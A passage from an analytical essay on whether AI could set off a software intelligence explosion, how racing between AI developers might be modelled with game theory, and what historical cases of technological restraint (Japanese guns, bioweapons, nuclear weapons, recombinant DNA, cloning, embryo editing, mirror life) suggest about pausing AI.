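His points about bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer, because they are reasons to think r would not stay constant. In 1960, one model projected from past growth that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. Growth had been accelerating, but it later slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Software must have limits as well. Davidson and Houlden, two researchers at the institute Forethought, make the distance to those limits one of the main quantities in their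 model of an explosion. An explosion that stopped after a thousandfold gain would not be a singularity in the mathematical sense, but it could still leave unaugmented people far behind.

### Estimates for AI

The same ratio of growth rates gives a first estimate of r for AI. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithms became about three times more efficient each year. The leading companies' staff and experimental computing also roughly tripled each year, so r comes out at 1, on the boundary.

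Other published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. One puts it at tenfold a year for all stages of development combined, which would make r about 2.1. Another puts it at only 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models, which would make r about 0.4. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. The estimates support that possibility but vary too widely to show that it would happen.

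These calculations treat research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks this is implausible. If it were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's alternative treats AI research as a large set of tasks. "Capability" is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency" is how much work it does on them with a given amount of computing. Each has its own version of r, and a software explosion requires both to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same hardware has to cover more and more tasks.

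Thorstad illustrates the first problem with a simple example. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth doesn't change, the whole process is at most ten times faster. This assumes that more of one kind of work can never make up for less of another. Tadepalli's formula allows some substitution, and people can also move to the tasks that AI cannot do. Those tasks would still limit research output, but with the degree of substitution Tadepalli uses, AI that could do nine-tenths of the tasks, with unlimited computing for them, could raise output to about 370 times what the staff would manage alone.

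Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, based partly on how quickly METR's time horizons have lengthened, and the returns on efficiency at 1.07. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both intervals include values at which progress would fizzle out. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. That share rose from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

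The 49 percent is the share of simulations in which AI's thinking could sustain the acceleration, given the model's assumptions. It is not the chance that an explosion will happen. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out two other constraints that could stop the acceleration, a shortage of computing to train models and a shortage of computing to run experiments.

### Would the machines run out of computing?

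AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Suppose a company has enough chips for a hundred such experiments a month. If automation gives it a million excellent researchers, they will choose the experiments more carefully, but they can still run only a hundred a month. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how far researchers and computing can substitute for each other. If σ is above 1, more researchers can largely make up for a shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, however many researchers the company has.

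In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is the usual r > 1. If σ is below 1, each discovery must make the next one easier, by enough that even a fixed number of human researchers could set off runaway improvement. They consider that fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted their spending strongly towards computing. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that what matters is the number of experiments close to the size of the best current models, rather than the total amount of computing. Those models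 grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that researchers can hardly replace experiments.

The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used one-third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its 2024 research and development computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other development. The error would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the second result could be badly wrong if it changed.

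One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more experiments every year. This works if researchers can learn enough about large models from small experiments, but not if experiments have to keep pace with the best models, because the same algorithms also make those models more powerful. People who disagree about an intelligence explosion often disagree about this, and a company could learn a good deal by giving some teams more researchers and others more chips.

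Training may also limit runaway improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm helps only those with enough computing power to use it. A company with excellent automated researchers but no new chips would then develop improvements it couldn't use. Past progress in software would be a poor guide to progress on fixed hardware, because computing power was growing at the same time.

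### AI doing AI research in 2026

In 2026, AI companies began publishing figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, says that AI is already speeding up the company's work, but that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. Fortune (2026) reports that by then Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

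Writing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research, because code may be longer than it needs to be and writing it is only part of the work of improving a model. Anthropic therefore also compared Claude with its researchers on decisions about what to do next in a project. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. They also report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Optimisation problems have a clear score, so a model can try thousands of variations and keep the best, but there is no such score to follow when working out why a training run failed.

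Technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and the higher estimate comes from employees of the company that makes the tool.

Cunningham and colleagues used these figures to test whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Historically, doubling the efficiency of algorithms has added roughly 4.5 points to this score. When r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points in turn double research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

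Opus 4.8, the best Claude model in their comparison, scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear advantage at that time. If it had since made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, productivity rose about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a twofold gain would imply only about 4 percent per point.

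Their conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining depends heavily on what counts as research effort. To cross the threshold, research effort would have had to grow about ninefold over those 16 points. Treating the eightfold increase in code as an eightfold increase in research would give about 14 percent per point and wrongly suggest that an explosion was almost under way. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company has quickly come to rely on AI for research, but this figure doesn't measure how much research it gets as a result.

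Clark's forecast that AI will probably build its own successor by the end of 2028 is about automation, and the table above shows that progress can slow down even with complete automation. When METR asked about acceleration itself in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective computing, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 8 percent. These answers predate all the 2026 measurements in this section, so they may now be too low.

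An acceleration could also be narrow or brief. If the software that runs a model's calculations on a chip is already 50 percent efficient, AI research can at most double its efficiency. Improvement there would be rapid for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues think capabilities are more likely to take off first in work that a machine can check for itself, such as programming and mathematics, than across the whole economy. This is an economic version of Chalmers's correlation obstacle. The effects of an explosion would then be limited at first, though narrow systems might discover methods that help with everything else.

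AI progress could also accelerate by another route, even if software r is below 1. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues show that this wider loop can sustain an acceleration even when software alone cannot. It should run more slowly because it requires building factories, power stations and data centres, which people can see under construction and decide whether to allow.

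## Does competition make the transition unavoidable?

Vinge thought that competition would prevent governments and companies from stopping a singularity, even if they had time to decide against it. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

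That argument makes four assumptions:

- Several rivals can make the next advance, so another goes on when one stops.
- The advance is worth a great deal to whoever has it.
- Nobody can reliably check whether a rival has stopped.
- The winner can keep the prize.

The first and last of these assumptions are in tension. If rivals are close enough to take over when the leader stops, they are probably close enough to catch up if it continues, which makes being first less valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate that adversaries can match the best AI models within months supports Vinge on the number of rivals, but it also suggests that a winner could not keep its advantage for long. Both assumptions hold only if the first to arrive can turn a short lead into a permanent one. That would take something like an intelligence explosion, and the evidence so far doesn't settle whether one would happen.

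Vinge compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which something small can set off, and said that people are free to choose the initial conditions. So he thought they could affect what kind of singularity they got, but not whether they got one.

### Why a neglected technology might arrive anyway

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a more general claim, the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. On this view, even if nobody funds a technology directly, progress in instruments and neighbouring sciences will in time make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort succeeds.

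This idea is discouraging for anyone hoping to stop just short of superintelligence. Banning AI research would not be enough if chips, neuroscience and mathematics kept improving, because building superintelligence would take fewer people and less money each year. But the conjecture has no timetable, and a delay of three centuries would be consistent with it. Bostrom also names two ways it could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop however long people tried, or people might never develop the one technology that provides some capability, even though they continued research on others. Successful relinquishment would be an example of the second. He adds that obtaining a capability doesn't imply using it.

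The conjecture doesn't explain why people would keep going. The political scientist Allan Dafoe suggested a mechanism in 2015, while defending technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. He called the mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". Societies may choose their technologies for many reasons, but those that choose badly grow poor or lose wars, and the survivors copy the winners. Dafoe thinks someone studying one laboratory for ten years will see people making real choices, but that across many countries and several centuries, competition visibly narrows the range of choices that last.

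Milner and Solstad make a similar argument about states in *Technological Change and the International System*. Countries adopt new technology partly to avoid being open to attack or coercion, so leaders do more to speed up adoption when they face more competition. But most of that technology comes from abroad, so governments can see that it works and whom it serves before they adopt it, as when they copy a neighbour's railways. A government racing to build the first superintelligence would have no such example. Selection by competition also requires survivors, so it cannot lead anyone to avoid a technology that destroys the winner along with the losers the first time it appears.

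### Two games

Game theory makes Vinge's argument more precise. Suppose two states each choose between racing towards superintelligence and holding back. If both hold back, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2, since both spend heavily and neither gets ahead. A state that races alone scores 4, and a state that holds back alone scores 1. Racing is better whatever the other state does, because 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 1. So both race and score 2, although both would prefer 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and if it describes the situation correctly, Vinge is right that good intentions won't help.

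Now suppose that a race by either or both states has a probability p of ending in a disaster that scores −10 for both. At p = 0.1, a state that races alone has a 90% chance of scoring 4 and a 10% chance of scoring −10, for an average of 2.6.

| What the two states do | Score with no risk | Average score at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| You race alone | 4 | 2.6 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.8 |
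| You hold back alone | 1 | −0.1 |

If the rival holds back, holding back is now better, by 3 to 2.6. The switch comes when p reaches 1/14, or about 0.07. If the rival races, racing is still better, by 0.8 to −0.1, because the disaster threatens both states anyway. Each state does best by matching the other, so both racing and both holding back are now stable outcomes.

Whether a state should hold back depends on how much it trusts its rival to do the same. At p = 0.1, it should hold back only if it is at least 69 percent sure that its rival will. At p = 0.2, 31 percent is enough. The two states also have to roughly agree on p. If one puts it at 5 percent, its best choice is to race whatever its rival does, and a rival that puts it at 20 percent and knows this will race too.

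The scores are also a matter of opinion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Suppose a state in the game regards being left behind as no better than the disaster, so that holding back alone also scores −10. At p = 0.1, it would have to be 96 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. A worse disaster makes holding back more attractive. If it scores −100, the switch comes at a risk of about 1 percent.

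Some recent papers conclude that a race is close to unavoidable, and the game helps explain how they reach that conclusion. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) scores each side by its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Any pause for safety then lowers a side's score, so both cut safety work to the minimum. The score leaves out the disaster because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a future one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes the disaster, but finds that it cancels out when each side compares its options, because it would hit both, so each side's choice depends on its fear of the rival.

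The cancelling works only if the danger is about the same whether one side races or both do, so it fails if a second racer makes everyone more careless. In the game above, if a lone racer creates a 10 percent risk of disaster and a second would raise it above 17.5 percent, a state does better to hold back even while its rival races.

### How carefully would the racers build?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, which examines how many precautions the racers would take. Each of several teams has a randomly assigned level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, it has an 80 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance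 of causing a disaster.

A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The teams' "enmity" determines how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 0 they don't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for them as a disaster. The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when capability can vary by up to twice the amount a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

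| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them generally make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, so does knowing how the teams compare. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to cut corners, because doing so might not change the result and would make any victory it was going to win anyway more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak expects few such victories, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its own precautions to stay in front.

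*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later narrowed this result. Rivals who can see each other's progress may also find that they are far apart, in which case the leader can be careful and the others have little reason to try to catch up. Public knowledge is worse than private knowledge only when a small lead is enough to decide the race, and openness makes everyone safer when small leads count for less.

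The model doesn't directly test whether a race has to happen, because it assumes that every team is already racing and that one of them always wins. But its results suggest that the fear that Vinge's "someone else" will get there first is a poor reason to join. A team that enters because it expects to be more careful than the others can make every team less careful, including itself.

### When holding back pays

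Two models from 2026 let the players choose whether to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider a leading state and a lagging one. Each can race, with a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins, or pause to make its system as safe as possible. They measure the cost of a disaster in units of what a safe victory is worth. If the two states are level, the winner takes everything and small differences in capability matter a lot, the formulas give these results:

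- Below a cost of about 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to.
- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

The outcome can differ when one side is ahead. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning and a disaster would mean a loss of 2, the leader is willing to pause. The laggard would pause only if the loss were at least about 3.7, so it races in the hope of overtaking. A rival that is well behind may therefore be harder to restrain than the leader.

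Roussel and colleagues argue that people's estimates of the harm are rising, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. That evidence is thin. Their examples of government action come from 2023 and 2024, and one of them, President Biden's executive order on AI, was revoked after the change of administration. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The surveys the paper cites are more informative about the risk itself. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. The simple game changes type at about 7 percent, so the researchers seem to disagree about which type applies.

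*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) replaces the single choice with a race over time. Two companies can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. There is no danger as long as the leading company's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. The companies care only about those profits, and nobody forces them to slow down.

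Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, which is roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a slower pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing by both is unstable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows. Between the two values, either racing or a slower pace can last.

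With g = ½, α = 2 and β = 1, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race, earns 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. That small difference is enough to make the leader race. Both would have done better if the rival had also been willing to slow down.

Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. Companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, and the longer that gap, the bigger the lead a company can build by cheating before anyone notices. In the middle range of hazard, pacing can last only if the gap is short, but at a high enough hazard it lasts whatever the gap. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge was dangerous because the teams in their model choose once and can't react, but Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond if a rival speeds up,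 and the prospect of a response deters rivals from doing so.

These results weaken Vinge's case for an unavoidable race much more than his case for an unavoidable singularity. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when both states pause, one still builds superintelligence in the end, safely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep advancing as fast as safety research does, with no upper limit. Both models describe a slower and safer approach, but the players have no reason to stop for good in either.

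### Does believing it make it true?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about AI had given up on slowing it without much thought. She objected to comparing AI development to an arms race. The winner of an ordinary arms race gets to use the arms, but if the first superintelligence would probably kill everyone, there is no benefit in building it first. Someone who believes that has a selfish reason not to build it, even without a treaty. Persuading rivals of the danger may therefore do as much good as bargaining with them.

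In terms of the game, Grace says that p matters more than most people who talk about races acknowledge, and that argument and evidence can change people's estimates of it. She seems right, but she can't guarantee that everyone with enough computing power will be persuaded, and a few confident optimists could keep the race going.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raises the more basic objection that technology doesn't create itself. People decide what to fund and build, and calling the result inevitable excuses them from answering for it. His point about responsibility is hard to dispute, but it doesn't refute Dafoe, who agrees that people make every one of these choices. An engineer can refuse to work on a dangerous project, but if her employer replaces her the next week, her refusal has changed little beyond her own involvement.

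Belief in inevitability can also help cause the race. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin described a "collective fatalism in the industry". People in AI companies assume that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will, so they regard an indefinite pause as impractical. Their assumption is close to Bostrom's conjecture, but they are also the people developing the technology.

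The harm done by believing that a race is inevitable depends on the risk. When p is below 0.07 in the simple game, each state does better by racing, whatever it expects its rival to do, so the belief changes nothing. Above 0.07, a state should race if it is certain its rival will race, and hold back if it is certain its rival will hold back. Either expectation proves correct if both states share it. The belief is therefore self-fulfilling only when the risk is above 0.07, and many of the people who say a race is inevitable also say the danger is that large.

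### Who was racing in late 2026?

The leading companies have described their position in similar terms. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of the most capable models so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Martin, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within twenty-four hours. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

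Martin thinks the companies see a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Investors make slowing down harder. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint. There was some actual restraint: Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale, and companies paused some of their own training during the year. But Anthropic and OpenAI both had newer flagship models by November, and OpenAI's October mathematics papers came from a model it hadn't released. Outsiders could see that this model existed, but not how far ahead it was or what OpenAI was using it for. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that kind of information gap makes pacing fragile.

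The Chinese company Alibaba also had a plan for reaching superintelligence, which its chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that pointed to Alibaba when it opposed a moratorium. The institute argued that if the United States stopped alone, it would give China an enormous advantage. Vinge had said much the same in 1993 without naming a country.

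So far, events fit the part of Vinge's claim about a single competitor. No leading company stopped for good, and if one had, several others could have carried on. The calls for joint restraint are harder to interpret. Companies that would hold back if they trusted one another would make such calls. But so would companies in a true prisoner's dilemma, because they too do better under a binding agreement, even though they would break a voluntary one. A leading company might also welcome rules for selfish reasons, since, as critics of pacing warn, rules could protect the firms already at the top.

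An agreement with inspections would help tell these motives apart, because a company that only wanted its rivals to slow down would resist being inspected. Vinge's larger claim, that progress would continue even if all governments were afraid of it, has never been tested, because governments have not been that afraid and have not jointly tried to forbid it.

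## Have societies given up powerful technologies before?

Governments have never jointly tried to forbid superintelligence, but governments and scientists have held back other technologies. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the magazine *Wired* that they should do so again. He worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines out of individual atoms and molecules). All three might produce things that copy themselves, so one mistake could keep spreading. Joy thought any defensive shield would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic course, including limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for any other country.

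Max More replied a month later in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He put the chances of worldwide relinquishment at "practically zero". Governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though those weapons are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, so he saw no way for them to stop every company and hidden group from working on Joy's three technologies. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none because it would stop responsible people but not dangerous ones. He also objected that relinquishment would mean giving up technologies that might cure diseases that kill billions.

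Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, took a position between the two. He argued that nobody can abandon a whole field such as nanotechnology, because it results from the general trend towards smaller parts. A broad ban would push the work underground, and giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for a company or a country. But he accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He thought he and Joy disagreed only about how much to give up. His precedent was the computer virus, which copies itself but had done damage equal to less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefits of computers and networks. This is good evidence that societies can survive many small attacks, but it reveals little about whether they could survive a single very large one.

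All three men appealed to precedent, so the details of the precedents matter. A technology is easy to give up if it was worth little or if something else does the same job. It is harder to give up if a rival could cheat without anyone noticing. A pause of a few months is also much weaker evidence than one of fifty years.

| Technology | Advantage forgone | Could outsiders see cheating? | Substitute | How long restraint held |
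|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | Small in peacetime | Mostly, through village registers | Courts and a strong central government | About 200 years, but only in how people used guns |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful for a nuclear power | Rarely | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Since 1969 in the United States; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear weapons | Large | Usually, but not always | Protection by a nuclear-armed ally | Since 1970 for most states |
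| Recombinant DNA | Very large, but years away | Mostly, because few laboratories could do it | Weakened bacteria | About seven months, followed by rules that soon loosened |
| Human cloning | Small | Poorly | Other fertility treatment | Nearly 30 years |
| Editing genes that children inherit | Small so far | Poorly | Embryo screening | About six years before the first known breach |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Uncertain | Probably, for now | Individual mirror-image molecules | Two years, before anyone could make them |

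### Guns in Japan

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, wrote the best-known account of a society giving up a technology. Japanese smiths began copying Portuguese guns in the 1540s, and within a few decades armies were using thousands of them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Perrin claimed that after 1637 the Japanese gave up guns for more than 200 years and went back to the sword. He took this as proof that people can control technology. The reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine (*A Giant Step Back*, 1979) enjoyed the story but doubted that an oddity from a closed, feudal country during a long peace could prove this.

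Historians of Japan have since rejected most of the story. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) brings their evidence together. The 1588 decree ordering villagers to surrender their weapons was mainly about who could carry a sword, the mark of the warrior class. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops. In parts of the Kumamoto domain, they owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200.

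People did change how they used guns. An ordinance of 1610 made annihilation the penalty for any village that used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water, and courts settled many such quarrels instead. Lords and villagers also kept to an informal agreement not to shoot at each other. When villagers took guns to a protest, they fired them as signals. Each village controlled its own guns from day to day, and one man lost the use of his gun because his neighbours thought him selfish.

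Japan never gave up the gun, but Perrin was right that its military technology stagnated. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653 but only about 500 a year by around 1700. Flintlocks, which don't need a burning cord to fire, had reached Japan by 1643 but never came into wide use. The stagnation ended when foreign competition returned. American warships arrived in 1853, and within fifteen years domains armed with modern rifles had overthrown the government. This fits Dafoe's argument that competition limits which choices last, since Japan could neglect the gun only as long as no stronger power threatened it.

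### Biological and nuclear weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. Joy thought he did so because such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so American research would eventually have armed weaker states and terrorists. The United States also had less use for them than most countries, because it already had nuclear weapons, and germs act slowly, drift with the wind and can infect the side that releases them. But they still had some military use, as American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread an infectious cloud over a very large area.

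The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, with no inspectors to enforce it. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Defectors later described the programme, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted it had existed.

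This case supports both sides. More's prediction about partial relinquishment came true, as Vinge would also have expected: one superpower disarmed and the other took the opportunity to get ahead. Yet the Soviet Union gained almost nothing from its lead, because it could not have used the weapons against a nuclear-armed enemy without risking its own destruction. The United States did not restart its programme when it learned that the Soviets had cheated. So restraint can survive cheating when the cheater gains little, but most people expect superintelligence to be very valuable to whoever builds it.

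Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because they make a small state almost immune to invasion. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries knew how to make them. Nine countries have them today, and only North Korea has joined since More wrote that governments had failed to stop the spread. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan began work on a bomb and stopped.

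Many of the states that chose not to build nuclear weapons could rely instead on an ally's promise to defend them with its own. They also knew they would probably be caught if they tried, because enriching uranium takes large plants and other countries' instruments can pick up a test explosion. But detection sometimes failed. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and outsiders discovered how far it had got only after the 1991 war.

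More was too pessimistic about nuclear weapons, since four-fifths of the countries that could have built a bomb did not. But the countries that already had large arsenals mostly kept them. Joy suggested cutting the world's total to 100 weapons, and there are still more than 12,000. Governments did limit the number of owners, which helps a great deal if each new owner adds a little danger. If one superintelligence were enough to change everyone's position, though, having nine of forty capable countries build one would be a complete failure.

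### Pauses in biology

Scientists have sometimes stopped risky research without waiting for governments. In 1973 researchers learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as inserting genes from cancer viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

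In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under safety rules. For some experiments they required bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so researchers could do nearly everything they wanted more safely. The American government issued official guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1978 a new company, Genentech, had used recombinant DNA to make human insulin.

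Asilomar is the best precedent for pacing, but it depended on unusual conditions. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, most relied on public grants, and their researchers largely knew one another. Nobody was selling a product yet. Even so, the full pause lasted only about seven months, and it probably would not have lasted much longer once companies saw what they could earn.

Human cloning has been held back for much longer. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997, and many countries soon banned the cloning of people. No birth of a human clone has been confirmed since. Fear of detection can be only part of the explanation, because a clinic could probably have tried in secret. Cloning revolts most people, and couples who cannot conceive have other ways to have a child. Cloning is also difficult and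 dangerous. In 2018, Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They had transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two surviving babies.

Editing an embryo's genes is easier, and one researcher went against other scientists' call for restraint. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until people knew much more about the technique's safety and broadly agreed that it was acceptable. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that he had already done so, altering the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Clinics could already protect children from a father's infection by washing the sperm, so the edit wasn't needed for that. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

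He Jiankui's embryo editing stayed secret from the public until days before he announced it. He wanted recognition, so he had to tell people what he had done. An army or a company seeking an advantage would not have that reason to disclose its work. His experiment later produced a third child, and no one has confirmed a birth from an edited embryo outside it. But the restraint may be weakening. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, said it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

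The newest case is "mirror life", which doesn't exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally kill bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create it unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. They thought mirror life was at least a decade away.

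Most of the likely benefits don't depend on a living mirror bacterium. Chemists can make individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Researchers therefore give up little by not making the bacterium, and no company would lose a product by agreeing to the restraint. But two years of restraint have hardly tested it, because nobody could have made the bacterium in that time anyway. It will be tested if the work gets easy enough for one ambitious laboratory to do alone, as embryo editing did.

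### A search for more cases

A few famous examples could mislead in either direction, so some researchers have looked for others. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace founded, looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then choose promising ones to study.

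By October 2023 they had investigated three. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what each would have been worth:

- **Geoengineering**, in this case cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it: 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by the middle of this century.
- **Nuclear power**, in countries that blocked it: 1 to 10 billion dollars and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
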